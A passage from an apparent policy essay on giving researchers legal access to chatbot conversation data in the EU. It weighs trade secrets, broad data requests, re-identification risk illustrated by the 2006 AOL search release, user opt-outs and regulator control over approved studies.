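Companies have better reason to worry about trade secrets, such as the number of conversations in each country. The Commission says that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but can justify changing how researchers get it. Researchers might see the exact totals inside a secure environment and publish only percentages and ranges. Other scientists could not fully check the results from those figures, but could apply to repeat the analysis. This still seems better than METR's position at Anthropic, where the company itself decided what to redact.

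The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies also fear "fishing expeditions", broad requests with no clear purpose. Researchers reply that they can't describe a risk precisely before anyone has found it. This is a good argument in the case of chatbots. Before the press reported on users who believed they had made a mathematical breakthrough, few people would have thought to request data on them. A two-stage request could satisfy both sides. The company would first provide a broad table of subjects, and the researchers would then ask for a small sample from the ones that looked worrying.

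### Re-identification and control over the questions

In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by about 650,000 people, with each name replaced by a number. New York Times reporters soon traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches about her town, her relatives and her ailments. A long chatbot conversation usually reveals much more about the user than searches like these do.

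AOL put its file on the open internet, whereas researchers in a secure environment could not download the text, and the system would record everything they opened. Small samples and severe penalties for trying to identify someone would reduce the risk further. These measures make a leak unlikely, but a user may still not want a stranger to read about her divorce.

Providers could let users refuse to share their conversations with researchers. If refusal removed people from the data entirely, it would bring back selection bias, probably in the most sensitive subjects. As a compromise, providers could keep everyone in the automated counts but let users exclude the text of their conversations from human reading. Researchers could then compare the subjects raised by people who refused with those raised by everyone else, and correct for at least part of the bias. They would still have no access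 to the sealed conversations Christakis proposes, because a company that can't access data due to encryption can ask the regulator to change the request.

A legal right of access also shifts some control over which questions researchers can study from companies to public officials. One Irish regulator makes the final decision on every application involving ChatGPT, and it could favour cautious projects or come under political pressure. The EU publishes an overview of each request that a regulator sends to a company, so outsiders can see which questions were approved. But the regulator has to explain a refusal only to the researchers who applied. A public list of refusals would show whether projects on some subjects were repeatedly turned down.
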